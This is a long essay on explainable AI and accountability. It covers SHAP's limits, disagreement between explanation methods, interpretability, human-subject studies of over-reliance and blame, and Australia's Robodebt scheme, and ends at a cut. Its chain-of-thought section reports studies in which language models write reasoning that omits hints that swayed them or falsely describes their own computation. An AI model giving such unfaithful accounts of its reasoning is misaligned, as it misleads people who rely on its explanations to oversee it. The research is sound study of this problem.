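Suppose two lenders look at the same two facts: whether an applicant has a steady job, and whether she has paid her bills on time for a year. The strict lender approves people who meet both conditions. The lenient lender approves anyone who meets at least one. Our applicant meets both, so both lenders approve her. Each explains the approval with SHAP, using a reference applicant who meets neither condition. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, changing the facts to hers has these effects, which SHAP averages:

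| Order of changes | Strict: job | Strict: bills | Lenient: job | Lenient: bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bills first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two explanations are identical, but if the applicant lost her job, the strict lender would refuse her and the lenient one would not.

Someone who meets neither condition has the same problem. Compared with a person who meets both, SHAP assigns her −0.5 for her job and −0.5 for her bills at each lender. Fixing either one would get her approved by the lenient lender, but fixing only one would not change the strict lender's decision. The arithmetic is correct, but SHAP divides the credit for a decision among the inputs, and quite different rules can produce the same division.

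### Why the numbers can fit opposite models

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its theorem covers explanation methods with two properties. First, the numbers for all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output for the reference group. Second, if the model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's number depends only on that input's effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

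The theorem concerns a person who sees only these numbers and wants to know how the model would respond to a change in one input, for example whether a higher income would help her. It makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around her present value, and the reference group includes values outside the range she is asking about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near her case and another way further off. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but a plain weighted sum is not.

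Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the numbers can guarantee better results than guessing. For any such rule,

reliability when more income helps + reliability when it does not ≤ 1,

where reliability is the lowest chance of a correct answer across all the models in question. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5. Always answering "yes, it helps" gives 1 + 0. Nobody can guarantee more than that from SHAP values alone.

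A model with a single input shows why. Suppose a reference applicant with an income of 20,000 scores 1, and our applicant, who earns 50,000, scores 4. SHAP gives income +3, the whole difference. In one model, the score keeps rising beyond 50,000, so earning more would help her. In another, built for a scheme for people on moderate incomes, the score peaks at 45,000 and is falling at 50,000. Earning more would then lower her score, but SHAP still gives income +3.

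Explanation methods might work well on real models even without a guarantee that covers every possible model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average results. They proved that, for one family of simple curves, the explanation has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the curves. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether explanations could be used to predict the effect of raising or lowering an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. LIME and other methods that use only the area around a case could do better on simple tables, but no method did much better than chance on images.

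A simple remedy is to change the inputs and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues found the right answers in their experiments by making 20 copies of each case, varying one input and running the model on all of them. A lender could do the same with an applicant's income. A single query, with the job removed, would distinguish the strict lender from the lenient one. Counterfactual explanations use queries like this. But somebody has to choose which changes to try, because 20 yes-or-no inputs have more than a million combinations. An applicant also normally cannot query the lender's model at all.

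Another possibility is to assign importance to groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when inputs are correlated, explanations with one number per input fail even for some very simple functions, and that grouped explanations can succeed. For the strict lender, a grouped explanation could assign no importance to a job or a payment record alone and all of it to the pair. This would describe the rule better, though a model with many overlapping groups would be hard to summarise this way.

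### When explanation methods disagree

Developers often run several explanation methods on the same decision. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with such methods, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan.

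Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement by comparing the inputs that each method ranked highest. Suppose one method lists debt, income and age as the three most important inputs, in that order, and another lists debt, age and missed payments. The lists share two of their three inputs, so their feature agreement is 2/3. Only debt has the same position in both, so their rank agreement is 1/3.

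Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models trained on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on text. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed on 95 percent of the top regions, but the rankings that two other methods gave to individual pixels were practically unrelated.

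Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. LIME and SHAP gave the refused borrower different figures for income because they measure different things, and both figures were right. But a developer may struggle to choose which one to give the applicant. When Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people with machine learning experience, 86 percent of the responses indicated that the person either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. An organisation therefore has some freedom to choose the explanation that suits it. Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that explanations can be made to conceal what a model relies on.

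*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. Developers would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but agreement is not evidence that the explanations describe what the model does. For example, ten methods could all give our two lenders the same pair of numbers.

Even a single method can give different explanations depending on which of several equally good models the developer trained. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula, trained five kinds of black-box model to predict them, and explained each model with SHAP. In the formula, the share of available credit a person uses moves the score by 25 points on average, and late payments move it by 24. The SHAP results reversed that order for two of the five models,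 although all five predicted the scores well.

SHAP may have been right about all five models, since they belong to the same Rashomon set and models in such a set can differ in what they rely on. The experiment shows that a correct explanation of a model can be a wrong explanation of how credit scores work. Li's solution is to have language models write a set of explanations in words, which can express conditions like "late payments matter more for people with short credit histories". Li's system made better predictions when it used these explanations, in tests on lost customers, patient survival and clicks on live video. But Li measures faithfulness by how well an explanation matches patterns in the data, whereas the refused applicant needs to know about the particular model that refused her.

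An older test checks only whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the values an image classifier had learned with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and checked whether its heat maps changed. If a map looks the same for a trained network and a random one, it cannot be describing what the network learned. They also compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, turned out not to depend on the model or its training data.

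*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) cast doubt on the verdicts about particular methods by repeating the test with images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this time, because its maps highlighted the right object for the trained network but not for the random one. The result therefore depends partly on the task. Passing the test also proves little. SHAP would pass on our two lenders, because its numbers would change if we replaced either rule with a random one, but it still couldn't tell the two rules apart.

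### Do language models report what influenced them?

A language model can explain itself in sentences, without SHAP or a heat map. Many models now write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer, and developers train reasoning models to do this at length. One advantage of this text over the explanations discussed so far is that it can be part of the computation rather than an account added later, because the model produces its answer partly from the text it has already written.

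Many researchers treat a model's written reasoning as a true account of its computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from 2024 and 2025. In about 22 percent, the method or safety argument depended on this assumption. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 14 out of 35.

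Researchers test whether a model's account of its reasoning is true by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues ran this test with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a reader could not take length as a sign of honesty.

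The same thing could happen in the welfare agency. A caseworker might add a note to the claimant's file that reads "I think she is lying". If the agency's language model changed its recommendation because of the note, but then wrote three careful paragraphs about her late income reports, she would spend her appeal disputing the reports rather than the note.

Both of Chen's models are now old, and they may not have been typical. Young ran a similar experiment with 498 questions on 12 models that anyone can download, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How a model was trained predicted this share better than its size did. Newer models can evidently do much better than Chen's, though even the best left out the hint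 in about one case in ten.

Acknowledgment rates also varied with the type of hint. Models acknowledged hints about consistency only 35.5 percent of the time. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A high rate for one kind of influence is therefore weak evidence of a high rate for another, and nobody has a list of all the influences that might affect a benefits decision.

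Young also searched for keywords that suggest a model acknowledged the hint, and found them in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the information, but final answers may omit it because they are short and leave out most things. A keyword can also appear without any admission that the hint made a difference. Either way, a claimant who receives only the final answer gets much less information than an auditor who can read the reasoning. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall figures that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

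### Incomplete or unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that leaving out a hint does not make an explanation false. A network carries out a vast number of calculations at once, and any readable account has to omit most of them. The reasoning may be incomplete but still correctly describe the part it covers.

Zaman and Srivastava support this with other tests on the same explanations. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. An explanation passed if the answer changed, because this meant the reasoning had contributed to it. On small models, at least 80 percent of the explanations had failed the hint test. In many settings, more than a fifth of the explanations that failed the hint test passed the three-dots test, and in one setting 60 percent did. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint could affect the answer by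 changing the reasoning steps that led to it, even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

The researchers then sampled many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. For one model, this chance was nearly 90 percent with 16 attempts when the hint came from a professor. They think this suggests that the model had left out the hint for lack of space.

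That result is less reassuring than it sounds. If a model mentions the hint in only 13 percent of its explanations, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is

1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 0.89.

The claimant receives only one explanation, not 16. The other two models stayed below 50 percent, and extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting.

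Zaman and Srivastava are right that the hint test alone cannot show that written reasoning is worthless, and they don't claim that all of it is faithful. For accountability, though, an omission can do as much damage as a falsehood. If the caseworker's note decided the claimant's case, an explanation that omits the note doesn't help her, even if everything the model wrote about late reports played some part in the calculation. Barez and colleagues set a standard that seems right for a tribunal. An explanation can leave out most of the computation, but it must include every factor that made an important difference.

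Planted hints are also artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for the problem in ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

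Mistakes in a model's written steps are another clue that the steps may not show how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 a few lines later without comment. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong answer, so the model must have reached the right one some other way.

A model's written reasoning seems to reflect its computation more closely when the model needs that reasoning to reach its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model could not solve the problem without it. It also cites work from 2026 on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning to see whether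 they affect what follows, and links the result to task difficulty. A hard mathematical problem may force a model to work through its steps in writing, but a model can probably reach a yes or no about a welfare claimant without writing anything. Its written reasoning can then differ from the computation that produced the decision.

Nguyen and colleagues, who want auditors to treat a model's written reasons as evidence, reply that a forum judges people by the account they give, not by what happened in their heads. In their experiments, training three models on examples of norm-breaking shifted the models' written reasons from safety towards self-interest, so the reasons did carry information about the training. But instructions to the model could override the shift, so an auditor would also have to know those instructions. Even then, the auditor could not infer from the reasons which fact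 had decided a particular case.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can study the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, instead of the text it writes. This is called mechanistic interpretability. A common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict something, such as whether a statement is true. Other methods break the numbers down into features that correspond to recognisable concepts. To test whether the model uses a feature, researchers change it and see whether the output changes. Without that step, they would know only that the information is present.

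Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made a prominent case for interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that developers do not understand how their own systems work, and compared the goal to an MRI scan that would reveal what happens inside a model. He worried that training might produce systems that deceive people or seek power, and that such tendencies would be hard to find by watching behaviour. He thought people could not stop progress in AI but could still steer it, and he wanted interpretability to mature before the systems became much more capable.

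Internal analysis has shown that models sometimes describe their own reasoning incorrectly. Barez and colleagues describe research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network worked like a lookup table for adding something near 36 to something near 60, while other parts did addition. When researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the one. In another case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that arrived at 4, but readers could not have established from the text what internal analysis showed, which was that the model had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

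Researchers have begun to turn such case studies into general tests. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) check whether a model's written reasoning involves the same internal concepts as its direct answer. They then remove the shared concepts and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. If it drops from 80 to 30 percent, the answer depended on those concepts, whereas if it stays at 80, the reasoning only resembled the computation. They found that this resemblance does not reliably predict the effect of removing the concepts, so a test of faithfulness has to include the removal.

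*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares the content of a model's internal states with the content of its visible text as both develop. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the two followed more similar paths when the reasoning was faithful, particularly towards the end. If this holds for other tasks, an auditor with access to a model's internals could check its explanations without planting hints.

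### From finding a problem to fixing it

Finding information inside a model is easier than making the model act on it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 short medical cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model. The model recognised 65 (45 percent) of the 144 patients whom doctors had judged to be in some danger. A probe of its internal numbers separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract the 45 percent from the AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the information inside the model and its behaviour. Konrad and colleagues cite this gap to argue that understanding a model is different from being entitled to use it.

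The size of the gap is doubtful. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks pairs of patients, while the 45 percent is the share of dangers that the model caught, so subtracting one from the other does not mean much. A fairer comparison is the share of all cases judged correctly, which was 96 percent for the probe and 70 percent for the model, a gap of 26 points. Basu and colleagues scored the model's answers by searching for phrases like "call your doctor". When they used a broader search, the share of dangers caught rose to 73 percent and the gap as they had calculated it shrank to 25 points.

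There is also some doubt about what the probe detected. A doctor invented 200 of the 400 cases, and 132 of those were dangerous. The other 200 were real messages about patients, and only 12 of those were dangerous. A probe that labelled every invented case dangerous and every real one safe would be right about 320 cases, or 80 percent, which is better than the model did. The probe also did almost as well on the first layer of the network as on the best one. This suggests that much of the information was in the wording of the cases, where any good classifier might have found it, and that calling it "what the model knows" overstates the result.

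The attempts at correction are more informative. Basu and colleagues tried four ways of altering a model's internal numbers so that it would catch the dangers it had missed:

| Method | Missed dangers corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing labelled medical concepts, in a second model built to contain them | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising features associated with danger | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
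| Shifting one layer towards successful cases, at the highest strength | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Shifting the layer that the probe read best, at the highest strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Basu and colleagues found that changing medical concepts at random worked about as well as changing the relevant ones. Their second method had no effect, although they had identified 3,695 features associated with danger. Even the best method left 76 percent of the missed dangers uncorrected.

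Basu and colleagues tested only small models on a single task, and they had to train their own tool for finding features on just 400 cases. They did not try retraining the models, which might have worked better. They also point out that a hospital could use the probe as an alarm, without correcting the model, and send the cases it flags to a doctor. The hospital would first need to check that the alarm works on real patients.

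*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) is more hopeful about practical uses but admits that the field has often neglected them. Many studies use small models and examine how they predict a single word, whereas people use models to write whole documents. For 21.8 percent of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer complained about a lack of actionable results. The paper also cites a benchmark on which rewording the instructions or retraining the model often changed its behaviour more effectively than interpretability methods did.

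Some researchers would rather build language models that are easier to analyse, as Rudin recommends for scores. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gao and colleagues forced most of a network's connections to be zero during training. The parts responsible for a given behaviour were then smaller and easier to find. But such a network has to be far larger than an ordinary one to perform equally well, which makes the method impractical for current language models. It could also write misleading reasons, though researchers would have a better chance of catching them.

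## Do explanations help people judge decisions and assign blame?

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if people act on it sensibly. A caseworker might use an explanation to notice that a fraud score is wrong before she stops someone's benefits. If she misses the mistake, a tribunal might later use the explanation to decide who was at fault. Researchers have mostly tested these uses in separate experiments, and an explanation that helps with one may not help with the other.

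### Catching the system's mistakes

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments in which people had to choose between two answers. The experimenters gave some participants an AI system's advice with an explanation, and gave others the advice alone or no help. Haag compared how often each group was right. Because the tasks differed, he expressed each result as

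effect = difference in average accuracy / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how much individuals vary.

People given advice with an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, in comparisons covering 4,589 participants. They did better than people given advice without an explanation by only 0.09 standard deviations, in comparisons covering 7,706 participants. If the standard deviation were 15 percentage points, these gains would be about 8 points and a little over 1 point, so most of the larger gain must come from the advice itself.

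Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, the researchers didn't say how they assigned people to groups or excluded many participants from the analysis. Explanations added 0.05 in experiments with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The gain in the low-risk experiments could easily be due to chance. When Haag left out the high-risk experiments, the overall gain fell to 0.07, which could also be due to chance. He found no such pattern when he compared explained advice with no help, so the weaker experiments seem to have inflated the estimated benefit of explanations in particular.

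The type of explanation made no clear difference. The gain was 0.11 for explanations that show each input's importance (as SHAP does), 0.07 for similar past cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these figures are too uncertain to rank the methods.

### Following wrong advice

Accuracy figures like these count all mistakes together, so they can hide over-reliance, which means following advice that is wrong. A list of reasons can make a recommendation look well founded whether or not it is correct. Suppose caseworkers review 100 claims with a system that is right about 80 of them, and explanations make them more willing to follow it:

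| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 78 |

The agency could truthfully report that explanations had raised accuracy by four points. But caseworkers would miss 14 of the system's 20 mistakes, up from 10, and catching those mistakes is a large part of why the agency has people review the claims. If the system were right only half the time and caseworkers followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, explanations would reduce correct decisions from 65 to 60.

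In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, and recorded how often an AI's advice led them to correct a mistake or give up a right answer. About half the participants also saw a SHAP explanation. The AI was originally right 98 percent of the time, so the researchers altered its input data until half of its advice was wrong. On average, participants gave up a right answer for a wrong one 1.0 times and corrected a mistake 0.6 times, so the advice did slightly more harm than good.

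After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then divided the relationship between perceived transparency and following wrong advice into three parts:

−0.255 (direct) + 0.211 (through trust) + 0.217 (through responsibility) = 0.173.

People who found the AI more transparent followed more of its wrong advice overall. They also tended to trust it more and to hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes went with following more wrong advice. But among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent followed less wrong advice.

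This does not show that the explanations misled them. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random, and seeing one correlated only weakly (0.105) with following wrong advice. In a group of 200, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in seven. Participants who had followed the AI's advice may also have decided afterwards that the AI was clear and competent. The experiment is better evidence that a feeling of understanding does not protect people from bad advice.

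Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some had no help, some saw an AI's prediction with its confidence and its accuracy in earlier tests, and the rest saw all of this plus one of four types of explanation. None of the four types clearly made people's decisions more accurate by the standard the researchers had set in advance.

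The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect, and the odds that participants agreed with the AI more than tripled when it was high. That is sensible if the confidence is justified, but participants had been told the AI was 83 percent accurate, and it was right about only 63 percent of the loans they saw. In an analysis Cau and Spano had not planned, counterfactuals seemed to help people tell right advice from wrong. But participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP explanations, so an agency that chose the explanation its staff liked best might pick the less helpful one.

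### Are interpretable models easier to understand?

Rudin could reply that these experiments mostly test the post-hoc explanations she wants to replace. Haag confirms that such methods dominate the experiments he pooled. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested her alternative, interpretable models, more directly by measuring how well people understood both these and black-box models.

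The researchers used two public policy problems. One was to identify Portuguese students at risk of failing, so that schools could give them extra help. The other was to estimate house prices in King County, Washington, so that the county could decide which homes its tax assessors should visit. For each problem, they built two interpretable and two black-box models. Participants saw the details of a student or a house and predicted how the model would classify it. In a separate task, they saw the model's output and picked the input that had contributed most to it.

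Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how well people understood interpretable and black-box models. Participants did best with black boxes on both tasks and for both problems, partly because they misread the interpretable models. When shown a diagram of a decision tree, they often chose the input at the top as the most important, even when it wasn't. Suppose a tree first splits students by whether they live far from school, but then flags nearly everyone in either group who has failed a course before. Past failures matter more than distance, although distance is at the top. Extra information helped participants only when it did not confuse them.

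Even if a model belongs to a type that researchers call interpretable, a caseworker may not understand it, as Lipton had already warned. This suggests that Rudin's proposed mandate should require vendors to test whether the people who will use their models understand them.

It is weaker evidence against her main argument. A difference that is not statistically significant may still exist, and people can sometimes predict a model's output through common sense, without knowing how the model works. Anyone would guess that a student who has failed three courses is at risk. Such a guess would not have helped Rodríguez, the prisoner who needed a readable formula to show that an error on his COMPAS form had changed his score. Bell and colleagues did not set out to test whether people could use a model to prove such an error, and they say they are not endorsing black boxes in general.

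### Does an explanation change who gets the blame?

Lima and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations could shift blame from developers to the software or the person it harmed. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha tested part of this prediction in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 participants, who read short invented cases.

In the first study, a company's AI system rejects a job applicant called Taylor. Some participants read no reason for the decision, some read that Taylor lacked experience, and others read that the AI had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the company deserved. In the other studies, a hospital's AI system decides that Taylor's symptoms are not urgent, and after eight hours she either receives medicine or dies.

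Giving a reason did not by itself change how much people blamed the AI, the developer or the organisation using it. A discriminatory reason changed how much they blamed the developer and the organisation, but not the AI. In the job study, the reason participants read accounted for 17 percent of the variation in blame for the developer, 8 percent for the company and 1 percent for the AI. The third study had a similar result, though some explanations in it cited race, a factor that doctors have lawfully used in decisions about kidney disease. Taylor's death increased the blame for everyone, especially the hospital.

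These results count against the prediction that an explanation shifts blame towards the software. People who thought machines could be blamed still blamed the developer. But Lima and colleagues did not ask how much Taylor was to blame, and none of their explanations was a counterfactual about what she should have done differently. The worry that a claimant will blame herself for a late income report is therefore still untested.

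Because people responded to the content of an explanation, a false one can mislead them. If the AI had rejected Taylor because of her sex but the company's explanation mentioned only her experience, readers would probably have blamed the company and the developer less. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that developers could take advantage of this.

### AI, user or developer?

Other experiments leave explanations out and vary what each party did. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies about an AI system that makes money by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party had caused the loss and how much blame it deserved. The table gives the average blame in four versions of the story.

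| What happened | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person tells the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The person asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides both to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells the person to hack accounts, and the person does | 87 | 57 |

People mainly blamed whoever chose the crime. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, people blamed the human more in either role, perhaps because they thought a person was freer to refuse.

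In another study, the story included a developer who had skipped security tests. Participants thought the developer had contributed to the loss about as much as the AI had. They held the user less responsible than before, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Describing the AI in more detail had a similar effect. When Carro and Lagnado described it as a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had asked for the same thing. Ratings of what each part of the AI had caused fell only slightly or not at all. This suggests that a detailed technical account could make the person who used a system seem less responsible, even if that person's actions were the same.

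Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people held a human more responsible for a team's failure when the other team member was an AI than when it was another human. In four studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. An audit found the team responsible for a failure, such as discrimination against applicants, but did not identify which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, and gave the human 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI. This happened even when they imagined themselves as the human, though in the first study they still took slightly less than half the responsibility, with 48 points when working with an AI and 41 when working with a human colleague.

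The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Participants knew who had decided what in the hacking stories, but not in the loan stories, where they seem to have assumed that the human had more freedom to act. Nyilasy and colleagues found that beliefs about autonomy explained part of the difference in responsibility. The scales also differed. Carro and Lagnado's participants could blame everyone heavily, while participants in the loan studies had to split a fixed number of points between the human and the AI and could not assign any to the developer.

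The loan studies are more worrying for a caseworker, because the evidence about who did what is often unclear in real disputes. People may then hold her responsible by default, which could create a moral crumple zone. An explanation of the score would show which inputs raised it, but people in the hacking studies responded to other facts, such as who had chosen the harmful method and whether a developer had also played a part.

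### The people whose judgment counts

Matschak, Cau, Lima, Carro, Nyilasy and their colleagues recruited members of the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Cau and Spano's participants had little experience of approving loans and earned a bonus of £0.12 for each correct answer. A loan officer who has used a system for a year may have learned when to distrust it, or may have stopped reading its explanations.

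Participants in the blame studies also had only a short written account, which in the loan studies did not say which team member had caused the failure. A tribunal has to find out who caused it, and can question the agency, order the vendor to produce documents and hire an expert. It also has to apply legal tests, whereas the participants only rated blame on a scale. Judges might therefore get more from an explanation than these participants did, and auditors might use explanations to look for patterns across thousands of cases. None of these experiments tested judges, auditors or regulators, although accountability depends heavily on how they use explanations.

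The public's judgments still matter, because ordinary people serve on juries and vote for legislators. Carro and Lagnado point out that courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. If jurors share the habits these studies found, a user's lawyer could reduce the client's share of the blame by describing the software as a collection of separate parts.

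## What happened when automated systems caused harm

Courts, tribunals and public inquiries have had to assign blame in real cases, with evidence and powers that the participants in these experiments lacked. Six cases help to test the argument that explanations achieve little unless someone also traces the responsible party, takes the case to a forum and gets the forum to act. In two of them, people inside the organisation could easily have explained the fault, but the victims still waited years. In another, the victims won because there was no explanation.

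### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which involved no machine learning, began in 2015. According to a summary by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to 2010–11. Officials compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. They then often divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

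Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, or A$26,000. She then loses her job and spends the next 13 fortnights on a benefit, truthfully reporting that she has no income. Averaging the A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on the benefit. If the benefit were A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150, an income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$425. The department would therefore demand 13 × 425 = A$5,525 from her, even though she owed nothing.

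The method gives the right answer only for people with steady incomes. An expert who studied it for the inquiry wrote in The Conversation that it was especially unsuitable for students because the tax and academic years do not coincide.

People needed only simple division to understand the mistake, but the department did not tell them how it had calculated their debts. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the department's letters did not identify why or how a debt had arisen, and for some periods did not even include a phone number. People had to disprove the debt with payslips and bank statements that could be several years old.

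Vredenburgh used this scheme as an example of how a simple description of a rule can help people challenge it. That was probably true for individuals, but publicity did not stop the scheme. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that critics were attacking the scheme heavily by the end of 2016. The government kept raising debts based on averaging alone until November 2019.

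Officials knew more about the robodebt scheme's legal problems than the public did. SBS's *Legal advice showed the robodebt scheme needed changes to proceed* reports evidence that a department had "definitive" legal advice against proceeding with the scheme as designed, and that the advice was not passed on. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes how government lawyers sought advice in September 2017 to justify averaging when others were already questioning whether it was lawful.

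Two bodies that might have stopped the scheme did not. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated it in 2017 but left concerns about its legality out of his report. The Royal Commission found that this gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy", as The Canberra Times reported. At the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, Terry Carney ruled against the government five times. He later testified that he had lost his job there after these rulings, according to The New Daily (2024). The tribunal did not publish decisions at his level and the government did not appeal, so his rulings settled only the debts in those five cases. The claimants got everything the weak-chain argument requires (an explanation, a responsible party and a forum that acted), but the department kept sending the same letters to other people.

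The change resulted from a lawsuit in the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019 that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was unlawful. In 2020 the government agreed to refund the money it had collected through averaging, and a class action added A$112 million in compensation. In 2025, after the Royal Commission uncovered more about what officials knew, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

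It has been much harder to hold individuals to account. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations in July 2023. Albanese's statement that day, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted its description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also referred six people to the new anti-corruption body, which declined to investigate in June 2024 because it thought an inquiry was unlikely to find significant new evidence, The New Daily reported.

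The National Anti-Corruption Commission reversed its decision and began work in April 2025. It found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, of corruption. According to The Point (2026), one of the two had intentionally misled officers of another department who were preparing a Cabinet submission in 2015. But Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* quotes the commission's conclusion that there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence by either person. Eleven years after the scheme began, the public knows in detail who misled whom, but nobody seems likely to face a criminal trial for it.

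### Dutch childcare benefits

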